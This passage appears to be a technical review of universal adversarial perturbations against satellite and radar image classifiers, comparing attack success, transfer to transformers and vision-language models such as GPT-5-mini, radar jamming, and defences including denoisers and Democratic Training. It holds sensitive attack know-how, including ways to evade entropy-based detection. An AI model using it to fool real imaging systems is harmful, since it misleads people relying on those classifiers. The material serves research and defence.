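The matrices $\Sigma$ hold the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs. If the set contains one neuron, the formula reduces to $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two neurons. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.005, so the procedure picks neurons that tend to rise and fall together. Mutual information can in general capture non-linear dependence, as Bai and colleagues say, but their formula assumes normally distributed outputs and so measures only linear correlation.

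The table shows the accuracy of victim models built on the same public network that the attacker used. Each result is an average over ten patterns.

| Public network | UC Merced, clean | UC Merced, attacked | AID, clean | AID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.24% | 11.49% | 89.66% | 5.42% |
| ResNet50 | 94.48% | 14.35% | 90.44% | 6.82% |
| VGG11 | 90.76% | 28.28% | 89.80% | 16.14% |
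| VGG19 | 91.33% | 16.84% | 87.40% | 8.93% |

Accuracy falls by an average of 74.7 points on UC Merced and 80.0 points on AID. (The paper's figure of 75.96 for UC Merced comes from an error in calculating the drop for VGG19.) Most of the drop occurs whichever neurons are driven. Driving a single random neuron lowers accuracy by 63.0 points on UC Merced and 69.7 on AID, and driving twelve random neurons lowers it by 72.8 and 77.5, so selecting the neurons carefully adds only about two points.

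#### Victims with a different architecture

Bai and colleagues also tested the patterns on victim models with a different architecture from the attacker's network. They report that the twelve-neuron version lowers accuracy by 48 percentage points on UC Merced and 60 on AID.

These averages don't match the accuracies in the paper's table, which covers four source networks with five victims each. The 20 accuracy drops average 39.4 points on UC Merced and 54.0 on AID, so the attack still transfers, but less well than reported.

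Individual results vary widely. On AID, a pattern from ResNet18 reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 90.44% to 19.95%. On UC Merced, a pattern from VGG11 reduced MobileNet's only from 93.81% to 72.78%. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, VGG19 resisted patterns from the ResNets better than those from another VGG network. But VGG patterns transferred slightly worse to the ResNets than ResNet patterns did to the VGG networks, so the asymmetry on PatternNet may be specific to the classifiers tested there or to how the pattern was computed.

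The two studies aren't directly comparable. Bai and colleagues allowed changes of 16 gray levels instead of 10, which made their attack easier, but their attacker had no overhead images and no classifier for them, which made the attack much harder. Their ResNet and VGG victims all kept frozen layers from ImageNet training. They didn't attack a victim with every layer retrained, or one trained only on overhead images. Either could be more resistant, because its neurons would differ more from those of the public network.

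### Transformers and other newer classifiers

Wang and colleagues, Xu and Ghamisi, and Bai and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to relate each patch to all the others. Others use Mamba, a more recent architecture that processes the patches in sequence and needs less memory than a transformer.

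*Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* attacked both kinds, with a separate perturbation for each image and a budget of 16. Its surrogate is a ResNet50 trained both to predict the correct labels and to imitate the outputs of a Mamba network and an ordinary ResNet50. This training is meant to make the surrogate rely on features that also matter to other architectures. The table gives success rates on AID. The last column estimates the rate among images that the victim labeled correctly before the attack, assuming that the attack corrects none of the victim's existing errors.

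| Victim | Errors on clean images | Projected gradient descent | Distilled surrogate | Distilled surrogate, existing errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 (convolutional) | 0% | 16.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Swin (transformer) | 3.0% | 27.0% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 21.3% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 17.3% | 25.7% | 78.7% | 74.2% |
| Mamba-l | 2.0% | 11.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% |

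Perturbations made with a convolutional surrogate fool the newer architectures less often, but they still work on all of them to some extent. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 300 images, which would give each rate a margin of error of up to about six percentage points. Besides using a distilled surrogate, the method alters the image's low frequencies and attacks intermediate features. In a separate test with a simple momentum attack, using a Mamba network as a teacher raised the average success rate by about eight percentage points, from 53.8%.

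In *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) build on Xu and Ghamisi's mixing idea. They argue that blending two whole images can destroy the content the attack needs to target, so they blend only a random rectangle. They attacked convolutional networks that identify types of ships and aircraft, counting only images that every network had labeled correctly. On the ship images, their success rates on unseen networks averaged 8.84 points higher than those of the best competing method.

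When they rewarded the attack for smoother perturbations, its success rate against Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 47% to as much as 75%, which could matter for universal perturbations. Fine, grainy noise seems to exploit details specific to the surrogate. When the reward for smoothness was too strong, though, the attack succeeded less often against their other target models.

### Models that describe images in words

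Some newer systems, called vision-language models, take an overhead image and a question and reply in text. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked several of these models in *GeoThreat*. The attacker picks a target image, such as one of a parking lot, and changes a picture of houses so that the model describes a parking lot.

The attack computes a new perturbation for each image over 300 steps, with a budget of 16. It uses five versions of CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, as surrogates. It makes the attacked image resemble the target image in CLIP's internal representation, both as a whole and in its most important patches. Fu and colleagues used 500 pairs of images from UC Merced and SIRI-WHU, another overhead dataset. An attack succeeded if an automated judge scored the similarity between the descriptions of the attacked and target images above 0.5.

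| Victim | UC Merced image, SIRI-WHU target | SIRI-WHU image, UC Merced target |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (general, open) | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| GeoChat (remote sensing) | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat (remote sensing) | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (general, commercial) | 50.0% | 70.6% |

Without an attack, the success rate was 0% for every model. In the harder direction for the attacker, an older attack called AttackVLM reached at most 11.8% on GPT-5-mini with a single CLIP surrogate, so an attack built on a public model can sometimes work on a closed commercial one. With all five surrogates, AttackVLM reached 8.8% on GPT-5-mini, but its rate on LLaVA rose to 18.6%, from 6.2% with the best single surrogate.

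Fu and colleagues report that GeoChat and TeoChat were especially vulnerable when the task was to choose a scene class. For the descriptions in the table, however, the attack worked at least as well on LLaVA as on those two models.

### The untested case

None of these attacks on newer models uses one fixed pattern. No published study appears to have tested a universal perturbation on a vision transformer for overhead images, or on a remote sensing foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on overhead images and then adapted to many tasks. *REOBench* (2025) describes itself as the first study of robustness of any kind in these foundation models.

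Results from other fields suggest that success on convolutional networks may not carry over to vision transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), a paper on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, cites several studies that found limitations when universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks were applied to vision transformers.

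Foundation models may be more vulnerable to an attacker who computes the pattern on the model itself. Their developers often publish the weights, and users can freeze the model and train a small classifier on top. Bai and colleagues' attack worked best under these conditions, lowering accuracy by 75 to 80 percentage points. One pattern might work against every classifier built on the same foundation model, even if the classifiers have different classes.

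## Imaging conditions, image processing and defences that weaken the perturbation

Nearly all the success rates for universal perturbations on overhead images come from tests in which researchers added the pattern to a finished tile and fed the tile directly to the classifier. In practice, an image goes through several processing steps between the sensor and the classifier. An attacker who adds the pattern early in this process needs one that survives the later steps, and a defender can add more steps to remove the pattern.

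### From the sensor to the classifier

An optical satellite records brightness values, often with 12 bits each (4,096 levels). Ground software corrects them for the sensor's errors, sometimes removes haze, and warps the image to fit a map. It then stretches the contrast and converts the values to a 0–255 scale. The provider compresses and delivers the image. The user cuts it into tiles, resizes them to the network's input size and runs the classifier. The order of these steps varies between providers.

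A digital pattern could enter at any point after capture, such as in the ground station's software, in an archive or on the user's computer. Let $T$ stand for all the steps after that point. Most of them are roughly linear, so

$$T(x+v) \approx T(x) + T(v)$$

The classifier receives the processed tile plus a processed pattern, and the attack works only if $T(v)$ still fools it.

Contrast stretching can help the attacker. If a hazy scene uses only a quarter of the available range, the stretch multiplies all differences by four, so a pattern of ±2.5 levels becomes one of ±10. Map warping tends to weaken the pattern because it moves pixels by distances that depend on the terrain, which misplaces parts of the pattern, and because interpolation blurs the finest detail.

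When a scene is tiled, the attacker may not know where the user will cut it. The attacker can repeat a 256 by 256 pattern across the whole scene, so that every tile of that size contains the complete pattern, but wrapped around. If the cut falls 100 columns into the pattern, the tile starts with the pattern's last 156 columns and ends with its first 100. Universal patterns tolerate some shifting, although the whole-frame radar perturbations in *ULAN* lost much of their effect when misaligned.

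Shrinking an image weakens the fine detail in a perturbation. Reducing a 600 by 600 AID tile to 224 by 224 merges about seven pixels into one. If the software averages them, random perturbation values of ±10 shrink to a typical size of 3.7 and a fine checkerboard nearly disappears, but blotches 20 pixels wide keep almost their full strength.

JPEG compression has a similar effect. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 waves, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each wave by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the steps range from 10 to 121, and the larger steps are mostly for the finer waves. A perturbation made of random values of ±10 has a typical strength of 10 in every wave. On a smooth surface, the scene adds almost nothing to the fine waves, so a strength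 of 10 divided by a step of 100 rounds to zero and that part of the perturbation is lost. A perturbation of +10 over the whole block survives because it has a strength of 80 in the coarsest wave, where the step is only 16.

No published study appears to have measured how well a universal perturbation for overhead image tiles works after any of these steps. The available tests use perturbations computed for single images.

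### Sending the pattern as a radar signal

An attacker can interfere with a radar image before it is formed, because the satellite records echoes of its own signal and someone on the ground can send back a false one. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, sort radar attacks by where they enter the imaging chain. Many change the pixels of the finished image. Others model how an added reflector or a phase change would look and add the result to a single image.

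A jammer can't easily deliver a fixed pixel pattern, because a pixel's brightness depends on the sum of all the echoes from that spot, including their phases. Suppose that the ground returns an echo of strength 50 and the jammer one of strength 10. The sum is 60 if the waves line up, 40 if they are opposed, and

$$\sqrt{50^2 + 10^2} \approx 51$$

if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. The same jamming signal can therefore brighten a pixel in one scene and darken it in the next. It reliably adds 10 only where the ground returns almost no echo.

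*SAR-GPA* (2022) is the most direct attempt to send a universal perturbation by radar. Its jammer uses a metasurface, an electronically controlled panel that changes the phase of the waves it reflects. The method uses the Adam optimizer to search for a sequence of phase changes, with a universal perturbation as the reference. The paper reports that the resulting interference was imperceptible and fooled three standard recognition networks. The hard test of universality would be to apply one phase sequence to many unseen scenes whose echo phases the attacker doesn't know.

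Later studies mostly stopped using a fixed signal. In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mix the jammer's signal with the target's echo before the image forms, but tune the signal for each image. They search for the power, phases, extent and position that most disturb the classifier's output. In simulations with MSTAR vehicles, these signals fooled six classifiers on 71.3% to 99.4% of images. The average was 90.2% (the paper prints 90.88%), compared with 94.9% for DeepFool, which changes pixels directly. Signals tuned on one classifier fooled another in at most 75.57% of cases.

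This attacker needs the radar's imaging parameters and many queries to the classifier for the scene. A jammer could hardly get those while the satellite passes over. One signal that works on every scene would remove that need, so universality would be more useful to a jammer than to someone attacking image files.

Cui and colleagues instead adjust how strongly each piece of the vehicle's surface reflects and scatters radar waves, then simulate the entire imaging process. They report that this is over 30% more effective than digital attacks against convolutional networks and over 13% more effective against transformers. The altered surface is meant to work from several viewing angles, which makes it universal across views of one object, like the ground patch of Czaja and colleagues. *SAIPAS* uses simulated corner reflectors, which send radar waves straight back to the sensor, for the same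 purpose.

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* points out that very small pixel changes are sensitive to noise, filtering and denoising. It instead adds one, two or three simulated reflectors to each image. These fooled eight networks an average of 53.7%, 77.1% and 87.2% of the time, respectively, and withstood random noise and two common smoothing filters better than the pixel attacks in the comparison.

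### Fog, compression and smoothing

FogFool, the attack in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, applies the same idea to optical tiles by hiding the perturbation in artificial fog. It starts with a mask $M$ of Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for natural-looking random textures. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the attacked image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = 0.6\,(0.8\,M + 0.2) + 0.4\,x$$

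FogFool changes a fog mask in 20 gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss, and smooths the mask after every step. The fog looks natural, but nobody could shape real fog this way, so the attack is applied to image files. It computes a new mask for each tile.

The optimized part of the fog is small. Each step changes a mask value by one gray level, so 20 steps change it by at most 20. The formula multiplies this by 0.8 and 0.6, which leaves at most 9.6 levels in the final image, ignoring the smoothing. That is close to Wang and colleagues' budget of 10. The rest of the fog is ordinary, and most of the classifiers kept over 90% of their clean accuracy in ordinary fog of this density.

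The paper compares FogFool with projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, on UC Merced under two defenses. These were JPEG compression at quality 50 and total variation minimization, which drops half the pixels at random and fills in the image so that neighboring pixels differ as little as possible. The table shows the share of correctly classified tiles that each attack still fooled.

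| Attack | ResNet50, undefended | ResNet50, JPEG | DenseNet121, undefended | DenseNet121, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 21.6% | 100% | 23.8% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 22.8% |
| FogFool | 96.6% | 30.1% | 96.5% | 68.3% |

JPEG compression weakened FogFool's fog almost as much as it weakened the pixel noise. ResNet50 had classified about 385 test tiles correctly, so FogFool's lead over AutoAttack is about eight tiles, which could be due to chance.

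The gap under smoothing is much larger, which fits the expectation that smoothing removes fine grain but leaves broad structures. However, the fog leaves the scene with only 40% of its contrast, so the gap may also arise because smoothing removes real detail that the classifier needs. Applying the same smoothing to unoptimized fog would show how many of the errors come from this loss of detail.

I would expect a universal pattern to fall somewhere between the two.

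Universal perturbations contain larger, more recognizable shapes than per-image noise, but nobody has constrained them to be as smooth as fog. The fog formula could also be made universal by training one mask on batches of tiles.

### Cleaning the image before classification

A defender can train a network to remove perturbations. Xu, Yu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, place such a network in front of the classifier, which needs no retraining. They attack clean tiles with the iterative fast gradient sign method and train the denoiser $D$ to undo the damage. Its loss has three parts:

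$$L = L_{\text{app}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{per}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The appearance loss $L_{\text{app}}$ is the average pixel difference between the denoised tile and the clean one. The perceptual loss $L_{\text{per}}$ compares the two tiles' features inside a fixed ResNet18, and $L_{\text{cls}}$ compares the class probabilities from the same network. $L_{\text{per}}$ and $L_{\text{cls}}$ penalize tiles that look clean but still contain enough of the perturbation to fool a classifier, which an ordinary denoiser can produce.

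The denoiser was tested on UAE-RS, the public set of attacked tiles that Xu and Ghamisi generated with ResNet18. The table gives the average classification accuracy of the 15 other networks and, separately, the accuracy of ResNet18. HiNet is an ordinary denoiser with the same architecture.

| Processing | 15 networks, UC Merced | 15 networks, AID | ResNet18, UC Merced | ResNet18, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
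| None | 28.2% | 14.6% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 38.8% | 23.1% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Half resolution | 42.6% | 26.2% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Random color changes | 29.5% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| HiNet | 57.2% | 47.6% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Task-guided denoiser | 68.7% | 61.0% | 9.9% | 24.2% |

The task-guided denoiser beats HiNet by 11.5 points on UC Merced and 13.4 on AID, which is good evidence that the extra loss terms help. But it fails on ResNet18, even though ResNet18 guided its training. This is the white-box case, because the attacker also computed the perturbations on ResNet18.

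JPEG compression helped far less against UAE-RS than in the FogFool tests, despite the lower quality setting. Mixcut-Attack, which produced UAE-RS, uses features from other scenes. This probably creates broader structures than PGD does, and compression would preserve them. The effect of compression on one attack therefore predicts little about its effect on another.

Xu and colleagues did not test a fixed pattern or an attacker who adapts to the denoiser. An attacker with access to the denoiser could easily adapt by computing the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier together. They also give no accuracy for clean tiles passed through the denoiser, so any loss of accuracy in normal operation is unknown.

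*Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) replaces the denoiser with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. On UC Merced, it reports better results than the other defenses it compares, including the task-guided denoiser. "Universal" here means that one defense covers many attacks and classifiers. All seven attacks in its tests compute a separate perturbation for each image.

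### Training on clean and attacked tiles together

Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification*, build the defence into the classifier. They describe their method as distinguishing clean scenes from attacked ones, but it outputs a scene label and does not flag attacked images. They measure only classification accuracy.

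The network trains on clean tiles with labels and attacked tiles without them. A small network called the domain discriminator predicts from the features whether a tile is clean or attacked, while the feature encoder learns to produce features that make this prediction impossible. If the encoder succeeds, the classifier should treat both kinds of tile alike.

Another part of the training keeps the features informative by maximizing mutual information:

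$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

Mutual information measures how much the features $Z$ reveal about the input $X$. Suppose half of all tiles show forest and half show water. A feature that is 1 for every forest tile and 0 for every water tile has a mutual information of ln 2, or about 0.69, with the tile's type, while a feature that is 1 for a random half of the tiles has a mutual information of zero. Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for a deep network, so two more discriminators estimate it by learning to distinguish matching pairs of features from mismatched ones. Leaving this part out lowered accuracy on the RSSCN7 dataset by 3.5 points on clean tiles and 2.8 on attacked ones.

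The main comparison uses perturbations of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 gray levels:

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | New method, attacked | New method, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSCN7 | 7 | 74.3% | 75.4% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| SIRI-WHU | 12 | 63.1% | 77.5% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| UC Merced | 21 | 72.7% | 75.0% | 80.3% | 80.9% |

The defense lowers clean accuracy only slightly, by 0.8 points on SIRI-WHU and 1.9 on UC Merced. But the attacks were weak. An undefended network was still 72.7% accurate under attack on UC Merced, whereas PGD fooled the undefended networks in the FogFool paper on nearly every tile. Li and colleagues used the one-step fast gradient sign method and a version of PGD with its iteration step set to 1. They also appear to have used the same stored set of attacked tiles for all three classifiers, so the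 attacks were not adapted to the defense. They tested no universal perturbation and acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might do better.

#### Image entropy

The same paper reports that attacked images have higher entropy, calculated from the share $p_i$ of pixels at each gray level:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

On RSSCN7, the entropy of tiles attacked with the one-step method rose from 6.503 bits at a perturbation size of 0.01 to 7.237 at 0.30. The new method's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 26.7% over the same range.

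The correlation is real but not very specific to attacks. If every pixel in a tile has gray level 100, the entropy is zero. Adding 10 to half of the pixels and subtracting 10 from the rest raises it to one bit, whether or not the pattern fools a classifier. Random noise would also raise the entropy. Entropy also varies widely among unattacked tiles, since a lake has few gray levels and a town has many, so a single threshold would detect attacks poorly.

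### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the classifier attacked images with their correct labels. Against a universal perturbation, the defender would solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta, x_i + v, y_i)$$

by alternating between strengthening the shared pattern $v$ and adjusting the weights $\theta$ to resist it. Most studies of overhead images train against per-image attacks instead. In the UC Merced experiment by Li and colleagues, this lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3.

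The protection gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the attack used in training. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, training on pixel attacks gave almost no protection against added reflectors, while training on reflectors raised accuracy under reflector attacks by more than 40% on average. A network trained against per-image noise might likewise remain vulnerable to a universal perturbation.

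Sun and colleagues compared several defenses against targeted universal perturbations. One fine-tunes the network on ten universal patterns that the defender has precomputed. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, balances accuracy on clean images against stability. Selective feature regeneration adds units that rebuild features vulnerable to universal patterns. DensePure denoises each image several times with a diffusion model and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifications. The figures are averages over six networks, or seven in the top and bottom rows.

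| Defense | Images sent to the target class | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 12.6% | none |
| PGD training, any wrong label | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
| PGD training, known target | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
| Ten known universal patterns | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
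| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 points |
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |

TRADES and DensePure protect accuracy best under attack, but they lower accuracy on clean images by over ten points. An operator who rarely faces attacks would lose more accuracy from using either defence than from the attacks.

### Democratic Training

Democratic Training, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, exploits their finding that universal perturbations let a few neurons dominate the deep layers. They convert a layer's activity into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1 and calculate

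$$H_l = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of the neurons' shares of activity is ln 4, or 1.39, for four equally active neurons. It is 0.17 if one neuron has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. This entropy falls under a universal attack, whereas the gray-level entropy that Li and colleagues measured over pixels rises.

The defense needs no universal perturbation to train on. It takes at most 5% of the training images and changes each one in small steps to lower the entropy of a deep layer. It then fine-tunes the network on both versions:

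$$L = \alpha\, J(x_{\text{low}}) + (1-\alpha)\, J(x)$$

Here $x_{\text{low}}$ is the low-entropy version of the clean image $x$, and both keep the correct label. To classify $x_{\text{low}}$ correctly, the network has to rely on many features instead of the few that dominate.

One of the seven test networks was a ResNet50 for EuroSAT, so this is the clearest test of a defense against truly universal perturbations on satellite images. Repairing the network took 16 minutes and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The table shows the results for six kinds of universal perturbation. The untargeted perturbation succeeds if it changes the label, and the others succeed if the network assigns the image to the target class.

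| Attack on the EuroSAT network | Success before | Success after | Accuracy under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main direct method, targeted | 78.4% | 4.8% | 78.6% |
| Direct method based on PGD | 37.5% | 2.2% | 86.1% |
| Direct method that combines gradients | 77.6% | 3.3% | 81.1% |
| Generator of Poursaeed and colleagues | 75.7% | 10.6% | 90.0% |
| Visible patch over 2% of the image | 74.3% | 0.4% | 92.5% |
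| Main direct method, untargeted | 73.7% | 12.9% | 80.1% |

(The clean accuracy was 89%, so the two highest values in the last column probably come from a different sample of tiles.)

The generator and the untargeted pattern, which are the closest to the attack of Wang and colleagues, retained the most success. The defense was less effective against untargeted patterns in general, which still changed 30% of labels across six networks after the repair. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a weaker entropy signal, as the entropy values of clean and attacked images overlapped for an untargeted pattern on VGG19.

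All these patterns were computed before the repair. A new targeted pattern computed on the repaired EuroSAT network sent 36.9% of tiles to the target class and left accuracy at 55.9%. Sun and colleagues describe the success rate of such renewed attacks as very low, but that is generous for EuroSAT, which had the second-highest rate of the six networks. The repair roughly halved the effectiveness of an attacker who could compute a new pattern on the repaired network, and it worked much better against old patterns.

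A larger perturbation budget also helps the attacker. On an ImageNet network repaired with a budget of 10, patterns with a budget of 15 succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% at a budget of 10. Bai, Wang and Wen used a budget of 15 in their targeted attacks on overhead tiles.

### Finding and subtracting a fixed pattern

Reusing one pattern saves the attacker work but leaves the same trace in every tile. A defender who has collected $n$ attacked tiles can average them:

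$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i + v) = \bar{x} + v$$

If the brightness at a given position varies by about 50 gray levels from tile to tile, averaging 2,500 independent tiles reduces the random variation to 50/√2,500, or one level. A defender who then subtracted the average of clean tiles from an archive would clearly see a universal perturbation of ±10 levels. Perturbations made separately for each image would mostly cancel out in the average.

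A defender who has the pattern $v$ can check a new tile by taking its dot product with $v$. An attacked tile scores higher than its clean version by $\|v\|_2^2$. For a full-strength pattern on a 256 by 256 color tile, this difference is about 89 times the typical random variation in the score if pixel values vary independently by 50 levels. Neighboring pixels in real images resemble each other, so the margin would be smaller, especially for a smooth pattern. Subtracting $v$ from an attacked tile restores it, except where clipping or compression has destroyed information.

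The attacker can make averaging and subtraction harder by switching between several patterns, which a generator can supply. Unknown tile offsets would also blur the average. No published study appears to have tried either method on overhead images.

A drop in layer entropy can also reveal the attack, but an informed attacker can hide it. Sun and colleagues added a term to the attack's loss that kept the entropy high. On an ImageNet network, clean images had an entropy of 7.1 and ordinary attacked images 5.62. With the extra term, attacked images reached 7.07, while the success rate fell only from 76.4% to 75.9%. A detector that relied on entropy alone would miss these images. Democratic Training still reduced the success rate of these patterns to 0.1% or less, though the attacker had computed them on the network before its repair.

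Attack selectivity means that the predicted labels can help a defender detect an attack. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier soft-threshold defense based on this selectivity, but they don't explain how the defense works, test it against their own patterns, report its effect on clean accuracy or consider an attacker who adapts to it.

Their VGG19 result shows how strong this clue could be. The classifier assigned over 88% of attacked tiles to three classes that normally account for about 8%. In a batch of 20 unrelated clean tiles, the chance that ten or more belong to those classes is less than one in a million, while in an attacked batch of the same size, about 18 would be assigned to them. A defender could find the likely classes in advance by computing universal perturbations for the classifier.

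However, tiles from a real satellite pass are related. A long run of "forest" labels may only mean that the satellite is over a forest, so the defender would have to compare the labels with an older map of the same area. An attacker could also avoid the alarm by using the single-class attack of Bai, Wang and Wen.
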